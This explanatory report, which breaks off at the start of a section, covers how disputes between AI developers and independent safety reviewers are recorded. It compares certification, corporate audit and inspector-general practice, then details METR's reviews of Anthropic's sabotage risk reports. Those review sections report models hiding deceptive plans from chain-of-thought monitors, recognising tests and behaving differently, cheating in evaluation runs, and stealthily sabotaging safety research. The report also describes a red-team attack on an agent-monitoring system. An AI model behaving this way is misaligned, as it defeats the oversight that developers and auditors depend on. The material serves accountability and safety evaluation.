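# How unresolved disagreements between AI developers and their independent safety auditors are recorded

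## What counts as an unresolved audit finding

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, test their own systems and publish claims about how safe they are. Outsiders check some of these claims. An independent auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside person or body that examines a developer's safety claims or practices and reports its own conclusions. A finding is a specific conclusion that something is wrong, unsupported or missing.

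In the simplest case, the developer agrees with a finding and fixes the problem, and the finding is resolved once the auditor confirms the fix. A finding stays open if the developer disputes it, chooses not to fix the problem, or announces a fix that nobody outside the company has checked. A written record of the disagreement lets the next reviewer see whether an old problem has come back, and lets the company's board, a regulator or a court establish what the company knew and when.

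### Audit, evaluation and review

People in the field use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition for each. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is broader. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For audits of the most advanced developers, it would also require deep access to non-public information.

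A review can be narrower than any of these. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one such review in its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a "holistic review," the reviewer checks the developer's whole chain of reasoning, from test results to safety conclusion, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and may do this without running any tests.

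How a disagreement can end depends partly on the type of work. If an evaluator reports that a model completed a forbidden task in three tries out of ten, both sides can rerun the test, allowing for some random variation. But if a reviewer reports that a small staff survey doesn't support a company's conclusion, redoing the survey's arithmetic won't settle the disagreement. The company has to find better evidence, weaken its claim, or continue to disagree.

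### The outside bodies, and the word "auditor"

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence. It evaluates models, reviews companies' risk assessments and investigates incidents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments in its *Featured Research* as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

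Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also works on the risk of losing control of AI systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Transluce is a nonprofit research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs an industry group called AI Evaluator Forum. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers addressed before release.

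Stosz's group has "evaluator" in its name, and METR has refused the title of auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published no later than May 2024, says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested early on. It describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. All of it was covered by non-disclosure agreements, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release a model, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The first two conditions matter for unresolved findings because outsiders cannot read a finding covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and a developer that has not promised anyone it will act on the results does not have to reply to them.

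For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements that had obliged METR to submit reports for approval. Yet METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any participant could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had shaped its judgement, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. A criticism that an auditor drops before drafting never becomes a finding, so no record of disagreements can list it as unresolved.

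Some draw the line differently from METR. Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include METR staff, hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, but they count a 2025 METR review of Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Politicians and executives have left the question open. In a document that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, six technology companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators interviewed by NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which covered the document, said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports. Because the titles are unsettled, the useful facts about an outside body are its powers, above all whether it may publish a finding and whether the developer must answer it.

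### The life of a finding

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches its AI agents whenever they try to copy passwords. An auditor with access to the company's systems stages 40 attempts, and the software misses 12.

The evidence for a finding is often a mixture of documents, interviews and tests, some of it confidential. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, and a draft of its internal review. METR sent written questions, interviewed key employees and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its judgement to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. Time also limits the evidence. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what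 models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model and that it received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A developer can later object that a finding has too little evidence, even when its own timetable limited what the evaluator could collect.

The auditor then drafts the finding and grades it. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report used three grades, which measured how much an issue weakened the report's argument rather than how much harm the fault might do in the world. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, did not affect that conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect it.

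Before the report is final, the developer checks the draft for factual errors. For example, the company might show that two of the 12 missed attempts took place on a machine where the monitoring software was switched off for maintenance. The auditor would then remove them, changing the result to ten misses in 38 attempts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities for such corrections, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. A request to replace "the claim is false" with "the claim could be more precise" would be undue influence. In its 2026 pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, without asking for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

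The company then writes a management response, which gives its planned action or its reasons for taking none. If it plans a correction, it rewrites the monitoring software or withdraws the claim that the software catches every attempt. The auditor must then verify the correction, here by staging new attempts. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR the same cycle of testing, fixes, and more testing before the decision to release. The finding is closed only when the auditor withdraws it or agrees that the developer has corrected the problem.

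METR's 2025 review gives a rare count of findings as they moved through these stages. An earlier version contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Subtracting one set of totals from the other would be misleading because METR added some issues between versions and Anthropic resolved others that METR had raised only in conversation or separate correspondence. The totals show that the exchange changed the findings, but readers can't use them to trace any single finding from draft to closure.

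A later public case shows the gap between correcting a report and closing the audit findings on it. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a written argument about the danger its models posed. Among larger faults, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. In May, METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another that took into account changes Anthropic had not yet published. It promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but its findings still stood because it had relied partly on evidence from outside the report and judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

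### Five ways to stay open

The monitoring software can also show how findings remain open, with an invented reply from the developer for each.

The developer may dispute the facts, for example by claiming that the software raised an alert all ten times and the auditor read the wrong log. The entry must include both accounts, the evidence for each and, if possible, a test that would show which is right. A dispute over the auditor's reasoning also counts as an unresolved finding, but the entry should state the inference the developer rejects, because logs can't be used to settle it.

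A dispute over severity can look like a dispute over facts, but a later reader needs different information to understand it. Suppose an executive says of a monitoring tool, "It missed ten attempts, but none of those passwords opened anything important." Both sides accept the ten misses. The reader needs both severity grades and the scale behind each, because an auditor who grades by damage to the company's safety argument and an executive who grades by likely harm can differ without either making an error. If the entry is marked only "disputed", the reader may think the misses themselves are in doubt.

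A developer may also accept that a problem exists but decline to fix it, for example because the fix would slow its engineers too much this year. This is called risk acceptance. More testing would not settle the matter, because both sides agree the problem is real. The open question is who has the authority to accept the risk, so the entry should name the manager who made the decision, give the reasons, and set a date or event that will trigger a review. Without a date, a decision to wait can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

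An unverified fix is a repair that the developer reports but nobody has yet checked, such as "We repaired the software on 3 March." Of the five kinds of unresolved finding, it is the easiest to mistake for a closed one. The entry needs the date of the claimed repair, a description of the change, and the name of the person who will check it. Its status should stay "open" until that person reports, because a repair may deal with the ten attempts that the auditor staged and miss an eleventh that is slightly different.

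Last, the developer may accept the finding and object only to publishing it, for example because it would show attackers which attempts go undetected. Such an objection can be sound. In a discussion among evaluators that AISI wrote up, participants described a tension between openness about methods and preventing others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, and they left open what evaluators should share. The entry should state what kind of material the public version omits, why, who holds the full text, and whether the omission matters to the conclusion. METR did much of this in 2025, when it examined Anthropic's redactions, judged them reasonable on balance and identified those relevant to its assessment. For the 2026 pilot it applied a looser rule, noting a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several supporting details were removed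 without a note.

One finding can need two of these entries. A company might dispute how serious the ten misses are and also object to their publication, and resolving one disagreement would not resolve the other.

### Four questions for every case

The first thing to establish about a disagreement is where it was recorded. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Other evaluators are mentioned only in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave them unnamed there. If a disagreement appears only in the developer's document, the developer chose the wording for both sides.

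The company's reply to a finding should be signed by a named person, such as the head of security, so that a later board has someone to question. The signer should also have the power to order the remedy; otherwise they are only passing on someone else's message.

Who hears of the finding next also matters, because the auditor and the manager who refused it may have nothing left to discuss. Escalation means passing the finding to the chief executive, the board, a regulator or the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive the full report, and regulators in some cases, while outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version. Under that arrangement, a company's directors could know the details of an open finding while its customers didn't know it existed.

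It also matters how long the record lasts and who can read it. A web page can change overnight. METR kept its original 2026 review beside the updated one and recommended that readers consult the original, so a later correction by Anthropic could not erase the first judgement. Such a record may become useful only years later. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can help a company in court by documenting, before any harm occurs, that it took reasonable care. An unresolved finding in the same file could help the other side by showing that the company had been warned, and when.

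## How certification, corporate and government auditors record disagreement

Auditors in older fields follow written rules when clients reject their findings. The rules differ most in who can read the disagreement. Certification bodies keep it in a confidential file, internal auditors take it to the board, and inspectors general in the US government publish it. Auditors of public companies combine these approaches. Certification is the closest to AI safety auditing, because several AI developers already go through it.

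### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It covers an organisation's "management system" for AI, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and routine checks. To show that it meets the standard, a company hires a certification body, usually a private firm, whose auditors examine this management system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two.

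Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held the certificate, issued by the American firm Schellman. Amazon Web Services had announced its own certificate two months earlier, covering some of its services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Microsoft and Google hold certificates for some of their AI products.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 of 2015, sets the rules for the certification bodies. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2017) reproduces it without changes. Under the standard, a certified company may not use its certificate to imply that a product is certified. Anthropic's certificate therefore gives a customer some information about how the company organises its AI work, but very little about whether a particular Claude model is dangerous.

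Suppose a developer's own procedure gives staff one day to review each safety alert. An auditor samples 30 alerts and finds no record of a review for nine of them. The auditor records this as a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The entry must name the specific requirement, state the failure clearly and identify the evidence in detail. The auditor may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead, and may not suggest a cause or a solution, which are for the client to work out.

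The developer replies that six of the nine alerts were drills, which its procedure exempts, but the auditor reads the procedure differently. The audit team leader must try to resolve the disagreement and must record anything left unresolved. The two sides discuss it again at the closing meeting, where the auditors present their conclusions to management. Under a note in the standard, management has to understand a nonconformity but need not accept it. If the two sides still disagree, the team leader records their opinions and refers them to the certification body. The audit report must include any unresolved issues, and the certification body owns the report, so the client has no right to rewrite it.

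The standard doesn't specify what form this record should take. One certification body might write a paragraph for each side, with the evidence, while another might write a single line that doesn't show what the developer disputed.

ISO's other main text on auditing, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known as ISO 19011, is less strict. It says auditors "should" report unresolved diverging opinions and any significant obstacles they met during the audit. The previous edition, from 2018, had the same sentence. According to the introduction, the guidelines concentrate on organisations' audits of themselves or their suppliers, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the requirements for certification. An AI company could follow the guidelines when it audits its own safety team, but ignoring them would not affect any certificate it held.

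### What happens to the certificate

People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. Before they grant it, the certification body must have checked that the client's correction works for any major nonconformity, meaning one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. For a minor nonconformity, the body only needs to have accepted the client's plan to correct it. A company can therefore receive a certificate while minor problems remain uncorrected, but the next yearly audit must review what it did about them.

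A client that refuses to act faces deadlines. At a first certification, the certification body has six months from the end of the main audit to verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. After that, it must repeat the main audit before it can recommend a certificate. At renewal, the client must correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. Otherwise the certificate lapses, although the certification body can restore it within six months if the client finishes the outstanding work.

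The certification body must suspend a client's certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the client won't allow audits at the required frequency. A suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid and usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't resolve the problem by the certification body's deadline, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the failing parts of the business.

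The developer with the nine alerts can also appeal to the certification body, which must assign the appeal to people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision. They must gather the information needed to judge the appeal, consider earlier similar appeals, and record what they did. The certification body must report progress to the client, formally notify it when the process ends, and not penalise it for appealing. This is more than most AI evaluators and developers have agreed between themselves, though the client is still paying the firm that makes the final decision.

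Under these rules, a company can disagree indefinitely, because the certification decision does not depend on its agreement. If the nonconformity is major, however, the company must eventually correct it, win its appeal or do without the certificate. It cannot keep the certificate by accepting the risk.

Outsiders see almost none of this. A certification body must publish a description of its audit and appeal processes. On request, it must confirm whether a certificate is valid and give the client's name, the standard, the scope and the location. In exceptional cases, for example for security reasons, the client can have some of that information restricted. Everything else is confidential unless the client makes it public, and the certification body may disclose it only if the client consents in writing, the law requires it or the standard itself provides for it. A customer who asks about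 a suspended certificate should therefore learn that it is suspended, but has no right to learn that a dispute over safety alerts was the cause.

Certification bodies only have to keep records for the current certification cycle plus one full cycle, though national law may require longer. With three-year cycles, a disagreement recorded at the start of a cycle stays on file for about six years, and one recorded at the end stays for a little over three.

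Accreditation bodies, many of them government agencies, can also read the file. They check that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the Philippine Accreditation Bureau's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), for example, the certification body must describe how it records unresolved opinions and refers them onward, citing its own manual. The accreditation body then marks the answer as compliant, as a nonconformity, or as something to check on site. A certification body that habitually left client objections out of its files could therefore receive a finding of its own. The accreditation body checks the procedure but does not decide who was right about the nine alerts.

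Since 2025, certification bodies that work on AI have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. IEC (2025) describes it as adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the older standard's rules on disagreement still apply to audits under ISO/IEC 42001. The additions mostly concern competence and audit time. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, links the special competence criteria to the newness of this certification market. The final draft from ISO (2025) had a mandatory annex on audit length, which took into account the number of people involved in the organisation's AI life cycle. A developer has more difficulty dismissing a finding as poorly evidenced when the auditor understands AI and has enough days on site.

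### Internal audit

Large companies also employ internal auditors, who examine the company's operations and report to its board. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, sets the Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. Internal auditors work for the company, so they aren't independent in the sense that METR is. But like every AI evaluator, they have no power to order a correction, and their standards address that situation.

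Under Standard 13.1, if managers disagree with the results, the auditors must discuss the matter with them and try to reach a mutual understanding. If that fails, the auditors do not have to change any part of the results unless there is a valid reason to. The audit department must have an established method for both sides to state their positions in the final report and explain why they differ. Standard 14.4 requires a similar method for disagreements about recommendations and action plans, where managers may accept the finding and object only to the proposed remedy.

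In the safety alerts example, the head of the monitoring team could write that the six drills should not count. The internal auditors could keep all nine in the report and print that reply beside them. The final report must also name the people responsible for addressing each finding and give the date by which they plan to act.

Standard 11.5 sets a separate procedure for accepted risk. The chief audit executive, who leads the internal auditors, must judge whether management has accepted more risk than the organisation's own limits allow. A chief audit executive who concludes that it has must discuss the matter with senior management, and must take it to the board if senior management does not resolve it. Under the standard, the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk, and the directors may decide to accept it once they know of it.

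Suppose an AI company allows at most 1% of its alerts to go unreviewed. The head of the monitoring team admits that about 30% do, but says hiring more reviewers would delay a release. The chief audit executive raises this with the chief executive, who sides with the team. The matter then goes to the board, whose minutes should record what the directors heard and decided.

Delay can also count as accepting a risk. Standard 15.2 requires internal auditors to follow up on promised actions and track their status. If managers miss the agreed date, the auditors must obtain and document an explanation and bring the issue to the chief audit executive, who judges whether senior management has, through delay or inaction, accepted a risk beyond the organisation's tolerance. Repeated delay can therefore be taken to the board in the same way as an outright refusal.

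This procedure works only if the company has set limits on risk, because the chief audit executive compares management's decision with those limits. The board must also be willing to hear bad news from an employee whom the chief executive may dislike. The standards are meant to ensure this by having the chief audit executive report to the board, but they are professional rules that a private company may choose not to follow. The company owns the resulting record. Shareholders, customers and the public have no general right to read it, although a court can order the company to produce it in a lawsuit.

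### Auditing a public company's accounts

American law gives the auditors of public companies several ways to record a disagreement. The first is the audit opinion. In a clean, or "unqualified", opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly under accepted accounting principles. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair except for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole aren't fair. An auditor that couldn't get enough evidence to judge may disclaim an opinion. The auditor must give its reasons for a qualified or adverse opinion in the report and, if it can, state how the matter affects the accounts.

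Investors rarely see an adverse opinion on a listed company's accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, generally does not accept accounts that received a qualified or adverse opinion because they depart from accounting principles. A company in dispute with its auditor therefore has to correct the accounts, persuade the auditor or look for another one before it can file its annual report. Most disputes end in private for this reason, and the auditor issues a clean opinion that does not mention them.

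The audit committee, a group of independent directors, hears about disagreements earlier. Federal law makes this committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, including resolving disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees, writes the auditing standards. Its standard AS 1301 requires the auditor to tell the committee, before issuing the audit report, about any disagreement with management that could be significant to the accounts or the report, even if it has since been settled. Early differences don't count if they came from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest.

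AI auditing could usefully borrow the duty to report settled disagreements. If an AI company persuades an evaluator to drop five findings in a row, each conversation may have been reasonable, but directors who hear about all five can look for a pattern. Corporate auditors must also keep their working papers for seven years, so PCAOB inspectors can later check what they told the audit committee.

### Illegal acts and Section 10A

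Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies when an auditor comes across information suggesting that the company has broken the law. The auditor must first work out whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then inform management and make sure that the audit committee knows.

The auditor must take the next step only if it concludes that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to issue a modified opinion or resign. It must then report those conclusions directly to the board. The company has one business day to notify the SEC that the board has received the report, and must give the auditor a copy of that notice.

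If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

Escalation under Section 10A doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, because an auditor that doesn't receive a copy of the company's notice to the SEC must act itself. Many disputes would never reach this stage, because an honest difference over accounting judgement is not an illegal act. SEC rules treat both the notice and the auditor's report as nonpublic investigative records, so investors may learn of the matter years after the regulator does, or never.

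### When the auditor leaves

A public company could try to end a disagreement by replacing its auditor, but SEC rules require it to report the departure publicly within four business days. It does so under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form public companies use to announce important events. Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the company must disclose.

The company must say whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must disclose any adverse opinion, qualified opinion or disclaimer from the past two years. It must also describe any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, during that period or since, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Under the instructions, a difference of opinion counts as a disagreement even if nobody argued about it. The company must also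 disclose other "reportable events", such as the auditor concluding that it can no longer rely on what management tells it.

The company must then give the former auditor a copy of the disclosure and ask for a letter, addressed to the SEC, stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account and, if not, where it disagrees. Neither side can edit the other's text. The company files the letter publicly as an exhibit, normally within ten business days.

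The server manufacturer Super Micro Computer went through this process in 2024. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), told the audit committee in late July that it had concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls, and the board set up a special committee to investigate. EY resigned on Thursday 24 October, before issuing an opinion on the company's accounts. Super Micro filed its Form 8-K four business days later, on Wednesday 30 October.

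In its resignation letter, which the filing quoted, EY wrote that because of information that had recently come to its attention, it could no longer rely on the representations of management and the audit committee, and was unwilling to be associated with the financial statements management had prepared. This wording closely follows the reportable events in Item 304. Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day of the filing, in which the company also said that it disagreed with EY's decision to resign and did not expect the matters EY had raised to lead to a restatement of its past results.

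Later findings partly supported each side. In December 2024 the special committee reported that it found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts it examined did not support EY's conclusions. A new auditor, BDO, gave a clean opinion on the accounts in February 2025, but the company reported material weaknesses in its internal controls. Investors can still compare the main documents in the SEC's online archive. The filing did not disclose the information that prompted the resignation, so the public knows both sides' positions but not all of the evidence.

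### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit American federal agencies from within. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them some independence from the agency's head. An agency may refuse an inspector general's recommendation, but the rules mainly require that it explain the refusal and that Congress be told.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees executive agencies for the president, set out the basic procedure in Circular A-50, last revised in 1982. An agency that disagrees with a finding or recommendation must fully explain its reasons. If the disagreement is about what the law allows or requires, the agency must give its legal basis. The agency and the auditor must resolve the recommendations within six months of the final report.

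If an agency and its inspector general can't agree on a recommendation, the agency's "audit followup official" decides. This is a senior official whom the agency's head designates to oversee what happens to audit reports. The recommendation then counts as "resolved", even if the inspector general still believes the decision is wrong and the agency hasn't yet corrected anything. The circular also requires agencies to keep accurate records of each recommendation through both resolution and correction, and to tell the agency's head about any report still unresolved after six months, with the reasons and a timetable.

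The inspector general can then take the disagreement to Congress in a report made every six months. The agency's head must forward the report within 30 days and may add comments but not alter it. Amendments to the Act in 1988 required these reports to include any significant management decision with which the inspector general disagreed. Congress changed the required contents in December 2022, and the law now calls more broadly for information about management decisions on earlier reports and for every older recommendation that the agency has not completed. The inspector general reports especially serious or flagrant problems to the agency's head immediately, and the head must forward that report to Congress within seven days.

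One such record comes from a dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA). In June 2023 the agency's inspector general, Hannibal Ware, estimated that the SBA had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the money in those programmes. The SBA put the likely fraud at about $36 billion. Bailey DeVries, a senior SBA official, replied in writing that the inspector general's approach had serious flaws and significantly overestimated fraud.

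The two figures measured somewhat different things, since a payment can look suspicious and turn out to be legitimate. Readers can tell because both sides published their numbers and methods, and because a named official signed the agency's reply. The two sides disagreed about evidence and reasoning, so a followup official's decision would not have settled the matter. The disagreement stayed open, and anyone who later cited the $200 billion figure could also find the objection to it.

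Inspectors general must post their audit reports online within three days of giving the agency the final version. Since the 2022 changes, a private company named in a report has had 30 days to send a written response, which the inspector general attaches to the online report. An AI developer that sells to the government could use this right.

Inspectors general have limited independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including Ware, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. Ware's report remained public, but someone still has to follow up its open findings.

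### What AI auditing may lack

Each of these systems needs agreed criteria. A certification auditor has to connect every nonconformity to a specific requirement, and a financial auditor compares the accounts with accepted accounting principles. Many of the findings in METR's reviews concern whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion about risk. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how much evidence is enough to call the risk of sabotage very low. Without such a criterion, an appeal panel would have little except its own judgement to apply when a developer rejects a finding and the auditor stands by it.

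These auditors are also supervised. Accreditation bodies check certification bodies, states license accountants, and the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline them. This oversight strengthens an auditor's position in a disagreement, because a client can't easily dismiss a finding from someone who followed a recognised method and could be punished for carelessness. AI safety evaluators have no comparable licence, although some researchers have proposed an AI counterpart to the PCAOB.

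The client's need for the auditor matters at least as much. A listed company has to file audited accounts, and a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must correct its major nonconformities. The developers in METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, could withdraw silently. Item 304 covers only accountants, so a developer that stopped working with a safety evaluator over a finding would not have to file anything under it, and the evaluator would have no guaranteed chance to reply by letter.

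The internal audit and inspector general systems depend less on outside regulators, and some AI companies could adopt parts of them quickly. A board can set limits on risk, give an auditor direct access to the directors and require written reasons for every refusal. A contract can set a six-month deadline and let the evaluator publish its findings beside the company's reply. These promises lack the statutory backing an inspector general has, because the company can usually change them when the contract ends.

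## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, two in full and one in part. If Anthropic rejected its findings, METR could only record the disagreements and, with Anthropic's permission, publish them, because it had no certificate or audit opinion to withhold. Even so, the reviews are among the most detailed public records of disagreement between an AI developer and an outside reviewer, and METR improved its record-keeping with each one.

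### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. In its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company said it might later have to produce such reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as quietly spoiling safety research or planting a weakness in important code.

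Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of this kind. To support this conclusion, it argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next. Anthropic also went through nine specific ways sabotage could happen.

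METR agreed with the conclusion and with Anthropic's judgement that each of the nine routes added little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims, and it listed three significant issues in its published review.

One disagreement concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive plan would almost certainly reveal it somewhere in this text. METR replied that a model could learn in training not to mention such aims, and would then not need to reason about hiding them. Another disagreement concerned evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research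 or corrupting training data, which left open whether current models could do either.

The exchange led to at least one important correction. Anthropic first indicated on METR's checklist of assumptions that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write that way no matter what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

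METR had limited means of checking the other answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication, METR had conducted one such interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR published only the last version of this review, so the findings that Anthropic's revisions had removed are missing from the public record.

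### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR fixed this problem in its next review. Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. METR began its official review the next day, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and sent METR the new text on 3 March.

METR then published two reviews together, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first covers the text of 11 February, and the second covers the revised text. In the post introducing them on 12 March, METR (2026) recommended that readers refer to the first because it dealt with the report as METR had originally received it.

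METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It had two main objections to the evidence. The first was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims that the developer did not intend). METR suspected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, cheated in five, although METR warned that it had not run or checked the two sets in the same way.

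The second disagreement was about how Anthropic could show that Opus 4.6 was not skilled enough to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, but METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

The first review lists eight significant and 15 minor issues, and the second lists six significant and nine minor ones. The second review also adds an appendix that reprints every issue METR removed. In one of these, METR objected that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, although such goals could also arise in other stages. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped the objection and changed its rating of Anthropic's claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree". The appendix doesn't quote the new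 wording, so readers have to find it in Anthropic's report to judge the correction.

Other findings remained after the revision. METR had graded its doubts about evaluation awareness significant in 2025, and it did so again in both reviews. It gave the same grade in both reviews to its finding that the Opus 4.6 report had dropped a condition. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion had depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore this condition, but the revision of 3 March did not include it. A reviewer without the 2025 report could easily have missed the change.

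### Findings that METR settled in private

METR marked three issues in the first review as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why before it treated this as reassuring. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the issue, but neither organisation's report includes the explanation.

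The issue is closed, but outsiders can't check whether METR was right to withdraw it. The label at least lets readers know that evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive. Without the label, they couldn't distinguish a finding settled on confidential evidence from one METR had never raised.

Another of the three issues later became public. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour would never show up in testing, but it distrusted the results and did not publish them. METR thought Anthropic should include the score in the report anyway. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, and then added information to the 3 March version of the report. METR removed the issue from its second review.

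Private evidence did not always help Anthropic. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR kept the issue open as a minor one.

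### How METR recorded its findings in May

METR's third review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk across all of the company's models. The concern is that AI systems able to do scientific research by themselves could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that systems with dangerous goals could use the same ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk "very low".

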